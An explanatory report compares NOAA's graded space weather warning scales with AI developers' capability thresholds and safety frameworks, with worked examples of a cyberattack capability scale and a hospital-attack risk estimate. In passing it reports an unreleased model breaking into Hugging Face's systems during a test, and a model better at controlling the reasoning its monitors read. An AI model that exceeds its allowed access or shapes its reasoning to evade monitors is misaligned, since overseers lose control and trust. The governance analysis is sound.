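# Graded Warning Scales for Dangerous AI Capabilities: Lessons and Limits of Space Weather Forecasting

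## How space weather warnings and AI capability thresholds work

Space weather refers to disturbances in the space around Earth that begin on the Sun. Strong ones can disrupt power grids, block long-distance radio and damage satellites, so forecasting centres in several countries watch the Sun around the clock and publish notices when a disturbance is likely or has begun. In the United States, the Space Weather Prediction Center, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), does most of the civilian work. It uses graded warning scales, which are short series of numbered danger levels, each with a stated condition for reaching it.

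Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models have adopted a practice that looks similar to space weather warnings. They state in advance a level of dangerous ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards, and they test new models to see whether any has reached it. How much these companies can learn from space weather warnings depends on the details of each system.

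### Flares, radiation storms and geomagnetic storms

A solar flare is a sudden burst of radiation from the Sun. Its X-rays travel at the speed of light, reach Earth in about eight minutes and disturb the upper atmosphere on the sunlit side of the planet. High-frequency (HF) radio, also called shortwave, needs that part of the atmosphere to carry signals beyond the horizon. Ships and aircraft far from land can therefore lose contact for minutes after a moderate flare and for hours after an extreme one.

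Solar radiation storms consist of fast protons, which the same eruptions can send towards Earth. The protons cause errors in satellite electronics, wear down solar panels and black out HF radio near the poles. They seriously endanger astronauts outside their spacecraft and may expose people flying at high altitude over high latitudes to more radiation.

Geomagnetic storms arrive last and are the main concern for power grids. The strongest follow a coronal mass ejection (CME), a huge cloud of magnetised gas from the Sun that takes roughly one to several days to reach Earth. When it hits, Earth's magnetic field fluctuates, which drives electric currents through power lines and pipelines. *NOAA Space Weather Scales*, from NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center, states that at the top level some grids may collapse completely, transformers may suffer damage and satellite navigation may be poor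 for days. People have seen the aurora from Florida and southern Texas during storms at that level.

### The three NOAA scales

NOAA introduced three space weather scales in 1999: G for geomagnetic storms, S for solar radiation storms and R for radio blackouts. All three run from 1 (minor) to 5 (extreme). *Revisions to NOAA's Space Weather Scales* (Pechkis, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a review that NOAA commissioned, traces the five-level design to the Saffir-Simpson hurricane scale, which American users likely already knew.

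Each level of the NOAA scales comes with a list of possible effects, but a physical measurement alone determines which level applies. This makes the scales phenomenon-based. An impact-based warning would instead start from the expected harm to particular people or systems, usually combined with its likelihood. As Pechkis and colleagues explain, a storm's actual consequences also depend on circumstances that are unrelated to the Sun and that forecasters can hardly track.

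The G scale is based on Kp, an index of magnetic disturbance worldwide. Magnetometers at 13 mid-latitude observatories record how much the local magnetic field fluctuates compared with a quiet day. Each observatory's readings are converted to a value from 0 to 9 for every three-hour period, and Kp is the average of these values. A storm is rated G1 at a Kp of 5 and G5 at a Kp of 9. Kp moves in thirds of a unit, so a value of 8.67, written "9−", still counts as G4. The index cannot go above 9, however strong the storm.

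For the S scale, satellites in geostationary orbit count protons with energies of at least 10 million electron volts. The unit is the particle flux unit (pfu), which equals one such proton per second through a standard area and solid angle. The R scale uses the peak X-ray intensity of a flare, measured by the same family of satellites. Astronomers sort flares into classes A, B, C, M and X, and each letter represents ten times the intensity of the one before. The number after the letter is a multiplier, so an M5 flare is five times as strong as an M1. X is the highest class, so its numbers can go past 10.

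The cut-offs and average frequencies below come from NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center. The frequencies are per solar cycle, the roughly 11-year rise and fall in the Sun's activity.

| Level | G: Kp | G: per cycle | S: proton flux (pfu) | S: per cycle | R: flare class | R: per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 5 | 1,700 | 10 | 50 | M1 | 2,000 |
| 2 Moderate | 6 | 600 | 100 | 25 | M5 | 350 |
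| 3 Strong | 7 | 200 | 1,000 | 10 | X1 | 175 |
| 4 Severe | 8, including 9− | 100 | 10,000 | 3 | X10 | 8 |
| 5 Extreme | 9 | 4 | 100,000 | fewer than 1 | X20 | fewer than 1 |

The size of a step up varies between and within the scales. Each S level begins at ten times the proton flux of the level below, whereas the R levels rise by factors of five, two, ten and two. The frequencies also change unevenly. G4 is half as common as G3, but G5 is twenty-five times rarer than G4. The published tables also count days, which better show how common the lowest level is. G1 conditions occur on about 900 of the roughly 4,000 days in a cycle, or more than one day in five, while G5 conditions occur on four days.

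### Watch, warning and alert

A level describes how strong a disturbance is, while the type of notice indicates how sure forecasters are and how close the event is. As the National Weather Service defines the terms, a watch means that the risk of a hazardous event has risen significantly, but its occurrence or timing is still uncertain. A warning is a short-term, high-confidence prediction that an event is imminent or likely. An alert means that measured conditions have crossed a preset threshold. For geomagnetic storms, the lead time, or interval between the notice and the event, is typically one to three days for a watch and about half an hour for a warning. An alert has no lead time.

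Not every hazard gets all three. Pechkis and colleagues set out which notices the Space Weather Prediction Center issues, and at which levels:

| Hazard | Watch | Warning | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geomagnetic storm | G1, G2, G3, "G4 or greater" | G1, G2, "G3 or greater" | G1 to G5 |
| Solar radiation storm | none | S1 or higher | S1 to S5 |
| Radio blackout | none | none | R2 to R5 |

The gaps exist because the hazards travel at different speeds. A flare's X-rays travel at the speed of light, so by the time a satellite detects them, they are already disturbing radio on Earth. To warn of a blackout, forecasters would have to predict the flare itself, and the most they offer is a three-day forecast of the probability of R1, R2 and "R3 or greater" events. Protons are slower than light, so forecasters can issue a warning after an eruption. The Center bases this warning on satellite measurements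 and a statistical model that estimates whether a proton storm will come, when, and how strong it might be. A radiation watch days in advance would require predicting the eruption. Only a CME is slow enough for forecasters to see it leave the Sun a day or more before it reaches Earth.

### One eruption, 18 to 19 January 2026

A large flare in January 2026 set off all three hazards within about a day. Its X-rays peaked at class X1.9 at 18:09 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 18 January, causing an R3 radio blackout. Protons then caused an S1 radiation storm, which began at 22:55 according to forecast bulletins preserved in CCMC's *CME Scoreboard* (2026), a NASA-run public record of CME predictions and outcomes. Shortly after midnight, the forecasters expected the storm to remain at S1 until at least midday. By 10:40 it had reached S3, which has a threshold a hundred times higher than S1's,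 and the *News Archive* of NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center lists an S4 storm in progress later on the 19th.

The CME took longer to assess. A coronagraph, an instrument that blocks the Sun's disc to reveal faint material around it, had captured the cloud by about 18:30. Another, on the older SOHO spacecraft, had entered a scheduled data gap half an hour earlier, and at 00:30 the forecasters were still waiting for more images before estimating an arrival time. Their modelling then suggested the CME would arrive early on 20 January. In *G4 (Severe) Geomagnetic Storm Watch for 20 January UTC-Day* (2026), NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center reported a "fair measure of confidence" in the timing. The prediction logged on the scoreboard gave an arrival time of 01:00 UTC and a maximum Kp between 5 and 8.

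The cloud arrived six hours early, reaching the monitoring spacecraft upstream of Earth at about 18:55 on 19 January. The magnetic field there jumped from around 6 to around 86 nanotesla in four minutes. The radiation storm had probably already corrupted other readings from one of those spacecraft, the Advanced Composition Explorer (ACE), so forecasters lacked reliable measurements of the solar wind (the stream of charged particles from the Sun) as the shock passed. They still issued a "sudden impulse" warning, the notice that a CME is about to strike, valid from 19:20 to 20:00, according to The Watchers (2026), a news site on natural hazards.

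The storm began on the ground at 19:17, according to the British Geological Survey's *Geomagnetic storm update* (2026). That was about 22 minutes after the shock passed the spacecraft and three minutes before the warning's window opened. The shock had taken 25 hours to arrive from the Sun, so even a watch issued at the moment of eruption could have given only about a day's notice. The alert stage followed quickly, with conditions first reaching G4 at 19:38, according to *G4 (Severe) Geomagnetic Storm Levels Reached 19 Jan, 2026* (2026) from NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center. Kp peaked at 8.67, a third of a unit short of G5.

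Other countries' centres also issue notices, which can differ from the American ones because they serve particular regions. At 21:26 the Australian Space Weather Forecasting Centre reported G4 conditions worldwide but only G3 in the Australian region, and said that global conditions could still reach G5 (*ASWFC GEOMAGNETIC WARNING issued 2127 UT on 19 Jan 2026*, 2026).

### Where the lead time comes from

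In January the forecasters predicted the storm's level correctly but got its arrival time wrong. One storm is weak evidence of their skill, and the level is in fact the less well-founded part of a watch. Forecasters get the cloud's speed, width and origin from coronagraph images, and a model uses these to calculate when the cloud will arrive. The model does not predict the storm's intensity. Pechkis and colleagues report that forecasters estimate it from intuition and their experience of similar events.

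Forecasters mainly lack information about the magnetic field inside a CME. How hard a CME disturbs Earth depends heavily on the field's north–south direction, because a southward field links up with Earth's own and lets energy in. Palmerio (2025) notes in *Monitoring the Solar Wind Before It Reaches L1* that operational forecasts do not include this component until a spacecraft measures it directly. Without that measurement, it is understandable that watches stop at "G4 or greater". The Center's warnings do not distinguish G5 from G4 either. Only its alerts do, and it issues a G5 alert after the storm has reached that strength.

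Spacecraft take the direct measurement at the first Lagrange point (L1), about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun, where they can hold their position with little fuel. Solar wind travelling at 300 kilometres per second covers that distance in a little under an hour and a half, and at 1,000 kilometres per second in about 25 minutes, so the fastest clouds give the least warning. Palmerio contrasts these times with the warning users ask for, which ranges from a few hours to a couple of days.

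A monitor closer to the Sun would give more warning. During the G5 storm of May 2024, a research spacecraft, STEREO-A, happened to be upstream of L1. A later reconstruction by Weiler and colleagues, which used only data available at the time, found that its readings would have added about two and a half hours of warning. Their estimate of the storm's strength on one standard index came within 12 per cent of the observed value. Palmerio knew of no planned mission to put a permanent monitor upstream of L1. The European Space Agency intends to launch Vigil in the early 2030s, but that spacecraft will view the Sun from the side, according to the Met Office's *Landmark moment for space weather forecasting as SOLAR-1 becomes operational*.

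The newest American satellite at L1 launched in September 2025 as Space Weather Follow On–Lagrange 1, or SWFO-L1. It reached its final position on 23 January 2026, four days after the storm, and was renamed SOLAR-1, according to *SOLAR-1 Is Now The New Designation for SWFO-L1* (2026) from NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center. It entered operational service on 10 June, according to NOAA's *SOLAR-1 Transition to Operations on June 10, 2026* (2026). *NOAA’s SOLAR-1 enters new era of space weather monitoring*, an agency press release reposted by PreventionWeb, says coronagraph images are delivered within 30 minutes, while those from research spacecraft such as SOHO can take up to eight hours. Solar wind data should arrive within five minutes. The faster images let forecasters issue watches earlier, but the half-hour warning will hardly grow because the satellite is the same distance from Earth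 as the ones it supplements.

### Capability thresholds and dangerous-capability evaluations

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI model requires stronger safeguards or a new decision, such as whether to release it. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The threshold corresponds to a cut-off on a space weather scale, and the evaluation corresponds to the magnetometer.

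Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help people make a biological weapon. It sets the threshold at the point where the model would substantially help someone with only basic scientific training. To test this, the developer recruits volunteers with that training and asks them to plan a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. Half may use the model and the internet, and the other half may use only the internet. Specialists then grade the plans without knowing who used the model. If the volunteers with the model do far better, the developer treats the threshold as reached. It might then add filters that block dangerous requests, guard the model's files more closely against theft, or delay the release until both are in place.

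Even this simple case requires judgements that Kp does not. Someone has to decide what counts as "substantial" help, whether the harmless procedure is a fair stand-in for the dangerous one, and how large a difference between the two groups should matter. A Kp value also describes the whole planet over three hours, while the evaluation describes one model, used in one way by the people who took part.

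A public agency issues space weather watches, warnings and alerts, and it has no stake in whether a storm turns out to be G3 or G4. In AI, the developer generally writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and publishes them, often in a technical document released with the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the companies that have published such thresholds. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute and independent ones such as the non-profit METR also examine some models, but the company usually decides which safeguards to apply.

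Under the definitions of the three notices, a finding that a model has reached a threshold is closest to an alert, because it reports a measurement already made. A developer's statement that its next model might reach the threshold would be closest to a watch. But when the Space Weather Prediction Center issues a G4 alert, the disturbance is under way and currents may already be flowing in the grid, whereas a developer can report that a model could help with a weapon even if no one has used it that way or ever will. The finding is therefore an alert about the capability but closer to a watch for the harm. How much lead time it gives depends largely on the developer, which decides how early to test a model and how long to wait before releasing it.

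## The case for fixed levels tied to measurements and prepared actions

A developer that waits for test results before deciding how to respond will decide under pressure, because by then it has spent heavily on the model and competitors may be about to release theirs. Supporters of fixed levels want the developer to decide in advance which result would count as dangerous and what it would do. Once the results arrive, staff only have to judge whether the model has reached the level, which is a narrower question than whether it is safe enough. Outsiders can also more easily notice if the company changes the level.

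Fixed levels also help the people who receive a warning. An airline can write one procedure for S3 and another for S4 and train its staff in both, which it could not do for every possible proton flux. Forecasters, airlines and grid operators who share a few labels can coordinate without explaining their measurements to each other. Using the same labels for years also produces a record of how often each level occurs.

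Space weather forecasting provides good evidence for these practical benefits but almost none that fixed levels resist pressure, because NOAA has no stake in the result. Evidence for that claim has to come from how AI companies behave.

### How people use the NOAA scales

Pechkis and colleagues give the most detailed account, in a review for the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre within the Institute for Defense Analyses. During 2024 they held 172 "engagements" with 483 people, about ten of whom they counted more than once. These were 60 interviews, 81 responses to a public request for comments, 25 survey responses and six group events. The group events included 206 of the people, not all of whom spoke.

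The researchers approached people they knew or whom NOAA and other participants suggested. Because this is a convenience sample, its percentages do not describe space weather users in general. Aviation, satellites, power grids and emergency management are well represented, but the researchers could not reach anyone in rail, agriculture or precision drilling. The study's descriptions of what particular organisations do at each level are more useful than its percentages.

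One power grid operator uses the G scale together with its own magnetometers and measurements of the currents that storms drive through its lines. At G4 it alerts operational staff to prepare for trouble. At G5 it may start working through a written list:

- bring power lines and generating plants that are out of service back into use
- reconfigure the grid to reduce the storm-driven currents
- hold coordination meetings with the rest of the industry and manage power flows
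- restore supply if parts of the system fail
- advise local and national emergency managers on the likely extent of the effects

Airlines and air-freight companies have more steps, mostly for polar routes. Their procedures differ, but the study describes a common pattern:

| Condition | Typical response |
|---|---|
| G2 or S2 and above | Confer with space weather services, management and air navigation services |
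| G3 or S3 and above (G2 or S2 at some companies) | Consider a route that keeps satellite communications, and extra fuel for flying lower |
| S3 or below, but S4 or above forecast | Plan normal altitudes and carry the extra fuel; some companies plan no polar flights |
| S4 or S5 | Plan flights at lower altitudes |
| S4 reached during a flight | Advise the crew to descend |

The procedure starts with easy steps, such as a conversation at S2, and leaves expensive ones for later. Flying lower, for example, burns more fuel because the air is thicker. The steps are also ordered to meet deadlines, since an airline has to load the extra fuel before take-off if the crew is to have the option of descending later. A dispatcher can follow the procedure without knowing what a particle flux unit is.

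The airlines' example also shows that fixed levels make a response more reliable but cannot make up for measuring the wrong thing. Protons near the S scale's cut-off of 10 million electron volts cannot get through the atmosphere into an airliner at cruising height. Participants in the study cited research that puts the danger to passengers and crew at about 500 million electron volts and above. Airlines have therefore based an orderly response on a measurement that is a poor guide to the radiation on board.

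Other participants, most of whom worked outside the United States, valued the scales as a common language. One military organisation sends its units a dedicated message at G3 or R3 and above, telling them which equipment the disturbance may affect. Many foreign forecasting centres use the American levels in their forecasts or compare their own information with them. Participants also said the historical log helped them understand how often storms happen. Some who wanted new levels for the strongest storms insisted that G1 to G4 stay as they are, so that nobody would have to reclassify old events.

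Survey respondents, however, rated the scales only slightly useful on average, and several participants said they ignored the levels and worked from the underlying data. Just over a third of respondents had procedures based on the scales. The levels seem to matter most to organisations that must coordinate many people quickly, and less to specialists who can interpret the measurements themselves.

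### If-then commitments and AI Safety Levels

In AI governance, the equivalent of the airline's table is an if-then commitment, in which a developer commits to having stated safeguards in place, or stopping, if a model reaches a stated level of ability. The UK government's 2023 *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

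*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter if-then rule, borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The "if" half is a measurable sign of risk, and the "then" half is a measurable standard for the safeguard. For example, if a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, then its filters must stop 99 per cent of attempts to misuse it. The developer should also be able to show why these two thresholds keep the remaining risk below its declared maximum.

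Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first to build a whole policy around such commitments. It published the policy in September 2023 and organised it by AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. A model must move up to the next set when it reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect in May 2025, defined thresholds for two kinds of danger: weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research.

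The lower weapons threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model at that level needed ASL-3 safeguards, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights, the files that store what it has learned, from theft by criminals and other non-state groups. The higher threshold was the ability to substantially help state weapons programmes. Anthropic expected a model at that level to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet written.

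The policy also specified when to test. Anthropic would run a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. One trigger was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Another was that six months had passed, since people might have found better ways of using an existing model in that time. If Anthropic could not show that the model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

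Anthropic's 2025 policy is a clear example of a fixed-level system, although the company rewrote it in 2026. The 2025 version left a significant gap by setting no threshold for cyberattacks. It promised only "ongoing assessment", on the grounds that the right threshold and safeguards were still unclear. Just over a year later, cyberattack ability became the first danger for which OpenAI placed a model at its top level.

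### Thresholds in force in 2026

OpenAI uses two levels. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before a High model is released. Critical models also need them during development, even if the company never plans to release them.

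A model can reach Critical for cyberattacks in two ways. The first is to "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected, important systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is a working method of breaking in through a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

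Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and reserves them for threats that warrant its strictest safeguards. It runs "early-warning evaluations" to detect when a model is approaching one. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the company applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, so the threshold serves as a deadline. Version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, added an earlier stage of "tracked capability levels". According to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these lead to a proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical. The same update strengthened protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

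The European Union gives such thresholds some legal weight. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause very large-scale harm. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to submit a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and to leave a safety margin by acting at a lower score than the one considered dangerous. The margin is needed because tests can miss abilities and new ones can appear unexpectedly. Each company chooses its own tiers, so the Code does not create a common European level comparable to G4.

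### OpenAI's levels in practice

OpenAI's cybersecurity levels have already produced notices that resemble a watch, a warning and an alert. In December 2025 the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the scores behind this. On capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. The following February, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It had issued a similar notice about biological weapons in June 2025, about a month before a High rating.

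Both of these watches came true, which suggests that a developer can sometimes use the scores of its earlier models to predict that a later one will reach a threshold. But these are only two cases, and OpenAI both made the forecasts and decided whether its models had reached the level.

OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could no longer rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It moved Astra into more isolated computer systems, began monitoring all its work as an agent, and paused internal uses that did not meet the new security requirements.

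The alert came 25 days later, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra performed much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the host computer, and it took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

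OpenAI released the model on 3 September but restricted its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to selected testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company considered its safeguards much stronger than before, although Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read.

These events partly support the case for fixed levels. OpenAI had defined Critical before Astra existed, and it tightened security while the tests were still inconclusive. Without a stated threshold, it might have waited for more evidence, and outsiders would have had no standard for judging its announcement.

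The prepared actions were less convincing. A grid operator has its list of G5 actions before the storm, whereas OpenAI worked out much of its response as events unfolded. A separate incident prompted some of the largest changes. During a cybersecurity test, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. The break-in, rather than the thresholds, exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges had not previously covered every training run in which a model used tools.

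One rule from that August document does resemble an airline procedure, because it specifies a trigger, the people responsible, a deadline and what happens if they remain unsure. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

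### A worked example: a scale for AI help with cyberattacks

The illustrative scale below combines features of the NOAA scales and existing AI frameworks. No company or regulator uses it. The numbers are placeholders, chosen because testers could check them, and no evidence links any of them to a particular amount of harm.

The scale has four levels, C1 to C4, and uses three sets of tests. The first is 40 private capture-the-flag exercises of professional difficulty. The second is 20 serious software flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, so the model cannot have memorised the solutions. The third is ten fully updated, well-protected systems in which testers ask the model to find unknown flaws. The model works without human help and with a fixed amount of computing time.

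| Level | Warning | Alert | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Solves 14 of 40 exercises | Solves 20 of 40 | Monitor use for signs of attacks |
| C2 | Builds working exploits for 7 of 20 recent flaws | Builds them for 10 of 20 | Block requests for exploits, except from verified security professionals |
| C3 | Finds an unknown flaw in 1 of 10 protected systems | Finds one and builds a working exploit for it | Isolate the model during development, monitor everything it does with tools, and notify the government and the makers of the affected software |
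| C4 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in 3 of 10 protected systems | Does so in 5 of 10 | Stop further training and withhold release until an independent body has approved the safeguards |

At every level, the developer issues a watch when it estimates, from the scores of earlier models, at least a one-in-four chance that its next model will reach the alert score. The gap between the warning and alert scores is the safety margin. Each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

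Each of the three notices also requires a further stage of preparation. At a watch, the developer builds and tests the safeguards for that level. At a warning, it applies them to the model it is still training. After an alert, it must not release the model until an outside tester has confirmed that the safeguards work.

Suppose a developer's last two models built exploits for three and then six of the 20 recent flaws. The developer estimates a 60 per cent chance that the next model will manage ten, so it issues a C2 watch and starts building a system to verify security professionals. Halfway through training, the new model manages eight. The developer issues a C2 warning, switches on the blocks and limits its own staff's access. The finished model manages 12, which triggers a C2 alert. Because the verification system is already running, the release may be only a few days late.

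METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, suggests further rules that the scale could adopt. A developer would repeat its full tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every six months. It would have four weeks from the start of the tests to confirm that its security matched the model's abilities, and would halt further development of its most advanced models if it could not. The developer would also publish "early warning thresholds", scores below which it is confident that a model is not dangerous. These thresholds resemble the table's warning column.

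On the evidence OpenAI published, Astra would have reached at least C3, because it found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser. Whether it reached C4 would depend on a count across ten systems. OpenAI's own threshold refers to "many" systems, and the company judged for itself that its evidence was sufficient. That judgement may well have been correct, but an outsider cannot check it the way anyone can check whether Kp reached 9.

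### What existing frameworks have and lack

Most parts of the worked example already exist somewhere. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, in its 2025 policy, Anthropic all name levels and attach safeguards to them. Google DeepMind's tracked levels partly serve as warnings, and Anthropic's rule of assuming the worst when tests are inconclusive protects against missed abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features the companies' policies share.

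Measured conditions are much rarer. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance.

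Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting commitments a competitor has already made. The scores cover only what companies had written down by 2025, and a company may do more or less in practice than its score suggests.

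OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure for judging whether they do. In tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but someone who can keep trying may need only one request to succeed.

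Existing frameworks have no standard set of public notices either. OpenAI chose to announce its concerns about Astra in August, and described doing so as a matter of transparency. Under the METR template, a company would regularly forecast when a model will reach a threshold, but the forecasts would go to its chief executive and staff, and estimates to an outside auditor. Readers can compare two geomagnetic storms by their G levels, but AI companies don't share a scale. A reader therefore cannot assume that a High model at OpenAI is as dangerous as one at a tracked level at Google DeepMind.

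The main reason to fix levels in advance was to resist pressure, but the largest gap is here, because a company that writes its own threshold can also rewrite it. Stelling and colleagues found cases in which companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already revising its framework in August 2026, as its models reached the top level. A revision can strengthen a policy as easily as weaken it. Because the old wording is public, outsiders can at least compare the two versions, which they could not do with a series of private judgements.

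Legal penalties could make such changes more costly. California's law on advanced AI, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own published framework. That is a small sum for the largest developers, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A numerical threshold would make that easier to determine.

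## The case for judging overall risk instead of fixed levels

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, but the risk of harm also depends on who can use the model, which safeguards are in place and how well potential victims can defend themselves. When OpenAI released Astra, a model at the company's top cybersecurity level, it limited the most advanced abilities to selected testers. If criminals stole Astra and removed its filters, the model would be far more dangerous but its level would stay the same.

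Critics of fixed levels therefore want to base decisions on an estimate of overall risk. Some would state the likelihood and amount of harm in numbers. Others, now including Anthropic, prefer a written argument that outsiders can read and criticise.

### Warnings based on impact

Weather forecasters have faced a similar problem. A 70-mile-an-hour wind can bring down trees and strand thousands of people in a city at rush hour but may do little on an empty moor at night. Since 2011 the UK's Met Office has used impact-based warnings for severe weather, which take into account the likely disruption as well as the wind speed or rainfall.

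The Met Office places each warning on a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, and the position determines the colour. Red requires both high likelihood and high impact. Yellow can mean that minor disruption is likely, or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely. These two situations call for different preparations, so the Met Office publishes the grid with the warning to show readers which one applies.

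Most of the space weather experts whom Pechkis and colleagues consulted nevertheless preferred to keep NOAA's scales based on phenomena, because the consequences depend so heavily on local circumstances. The currents in a power line, for example, vary with the rock beneath it, the line's length and direction, and how the operator has configured the grid that day. The operator knows most of this and NOAA does not, so it makes sense for NOAA to report the disturbance and the operator to work out its effect on the network. An impact-based scale would also have to give the same storm different levels in different places, which would weaken the common language that many users value.

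AI developers know more about exposure than NOAA does, because they build many of the safeguards themselves and can see how people use their models. But they don't know how many people want to attack a hospital or how well each hospital has secured its computers. Most potential victims of a dangerous model are less able than a grid operator to plan their own response to a technical finding, which strengthens the case for the developer to estimate the harm.

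### Numerical risk thresholds

Some industries have numerical limits for risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for damage to a reactor's core to occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To check such targets, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. They break an accident into a chain of steps, estimate the chance of each step from tests and operating records, and combine the results.

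Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered how this could work for AI. A risk threshold might state that a model must not increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They found risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds when setting capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates could play a more direct role if they became more reliable.

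Researchers have since tried to produce these estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for tracing paths from a system's features to harm in society and recording the uncertainty along those paths. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks. They asked experts how an AI system with a given score on a hacking test would change how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. They also used language models to simulate more experts. This approach could help justify the cut-offs in a graded warning scale, because it connects a test score to an amount of harm.

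In a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards. A capability threshold would treat the last two cases alike, even though the experts thought the risk was almost four times as high without the safeguards. But these estimates are opinions, and such epidemics are too rare for anyone to check them against a record.

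### A worked risk estimate

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its new model would help criminals shut down a group of hospitals. The developer has set a limit of 0.05 shutdowns a year, or one every 20 years. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Estimate | Result so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that try to use the model for such an attack | 40 | 40 groups |
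| Share that get past the model's safeguards | 10% | 4 groups |
| Share of those that break in with the model's help | 25% | 1 break-in |
| Share of break-ins that shut the hospitals down before anyone stops them | 2% | 0.02 shutdowns |

The estimate is one shutdown every 50 years, which is within the limit. If each shutdown costs $500 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year.

The figure for the safeguards is doubtful, though. The 10 per cent might come from a test in which the model refused 90 per cent of malicious requests, close to the 91.5 per cent that OpenAI reported for Astra. Such a test measures single requests, but a criminal group can keep trying. If every attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, a group that tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The estimate then rises to 0.13 shutdowns a year, or about one every eight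 years, which is well over the limit. The model and its safeguards are the same in both calculations, which differ only in how the developer interpreted one test result.

If three steps in the estimate are each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the final figure is wrong by a factor of 27. Independent errors would partly cancel out, bringing the typical error closer to a factor of seven. But the errors are often related. For example, if the model is more capable than its testers realised, it may help attackers both to break in and to avoid being stopped.

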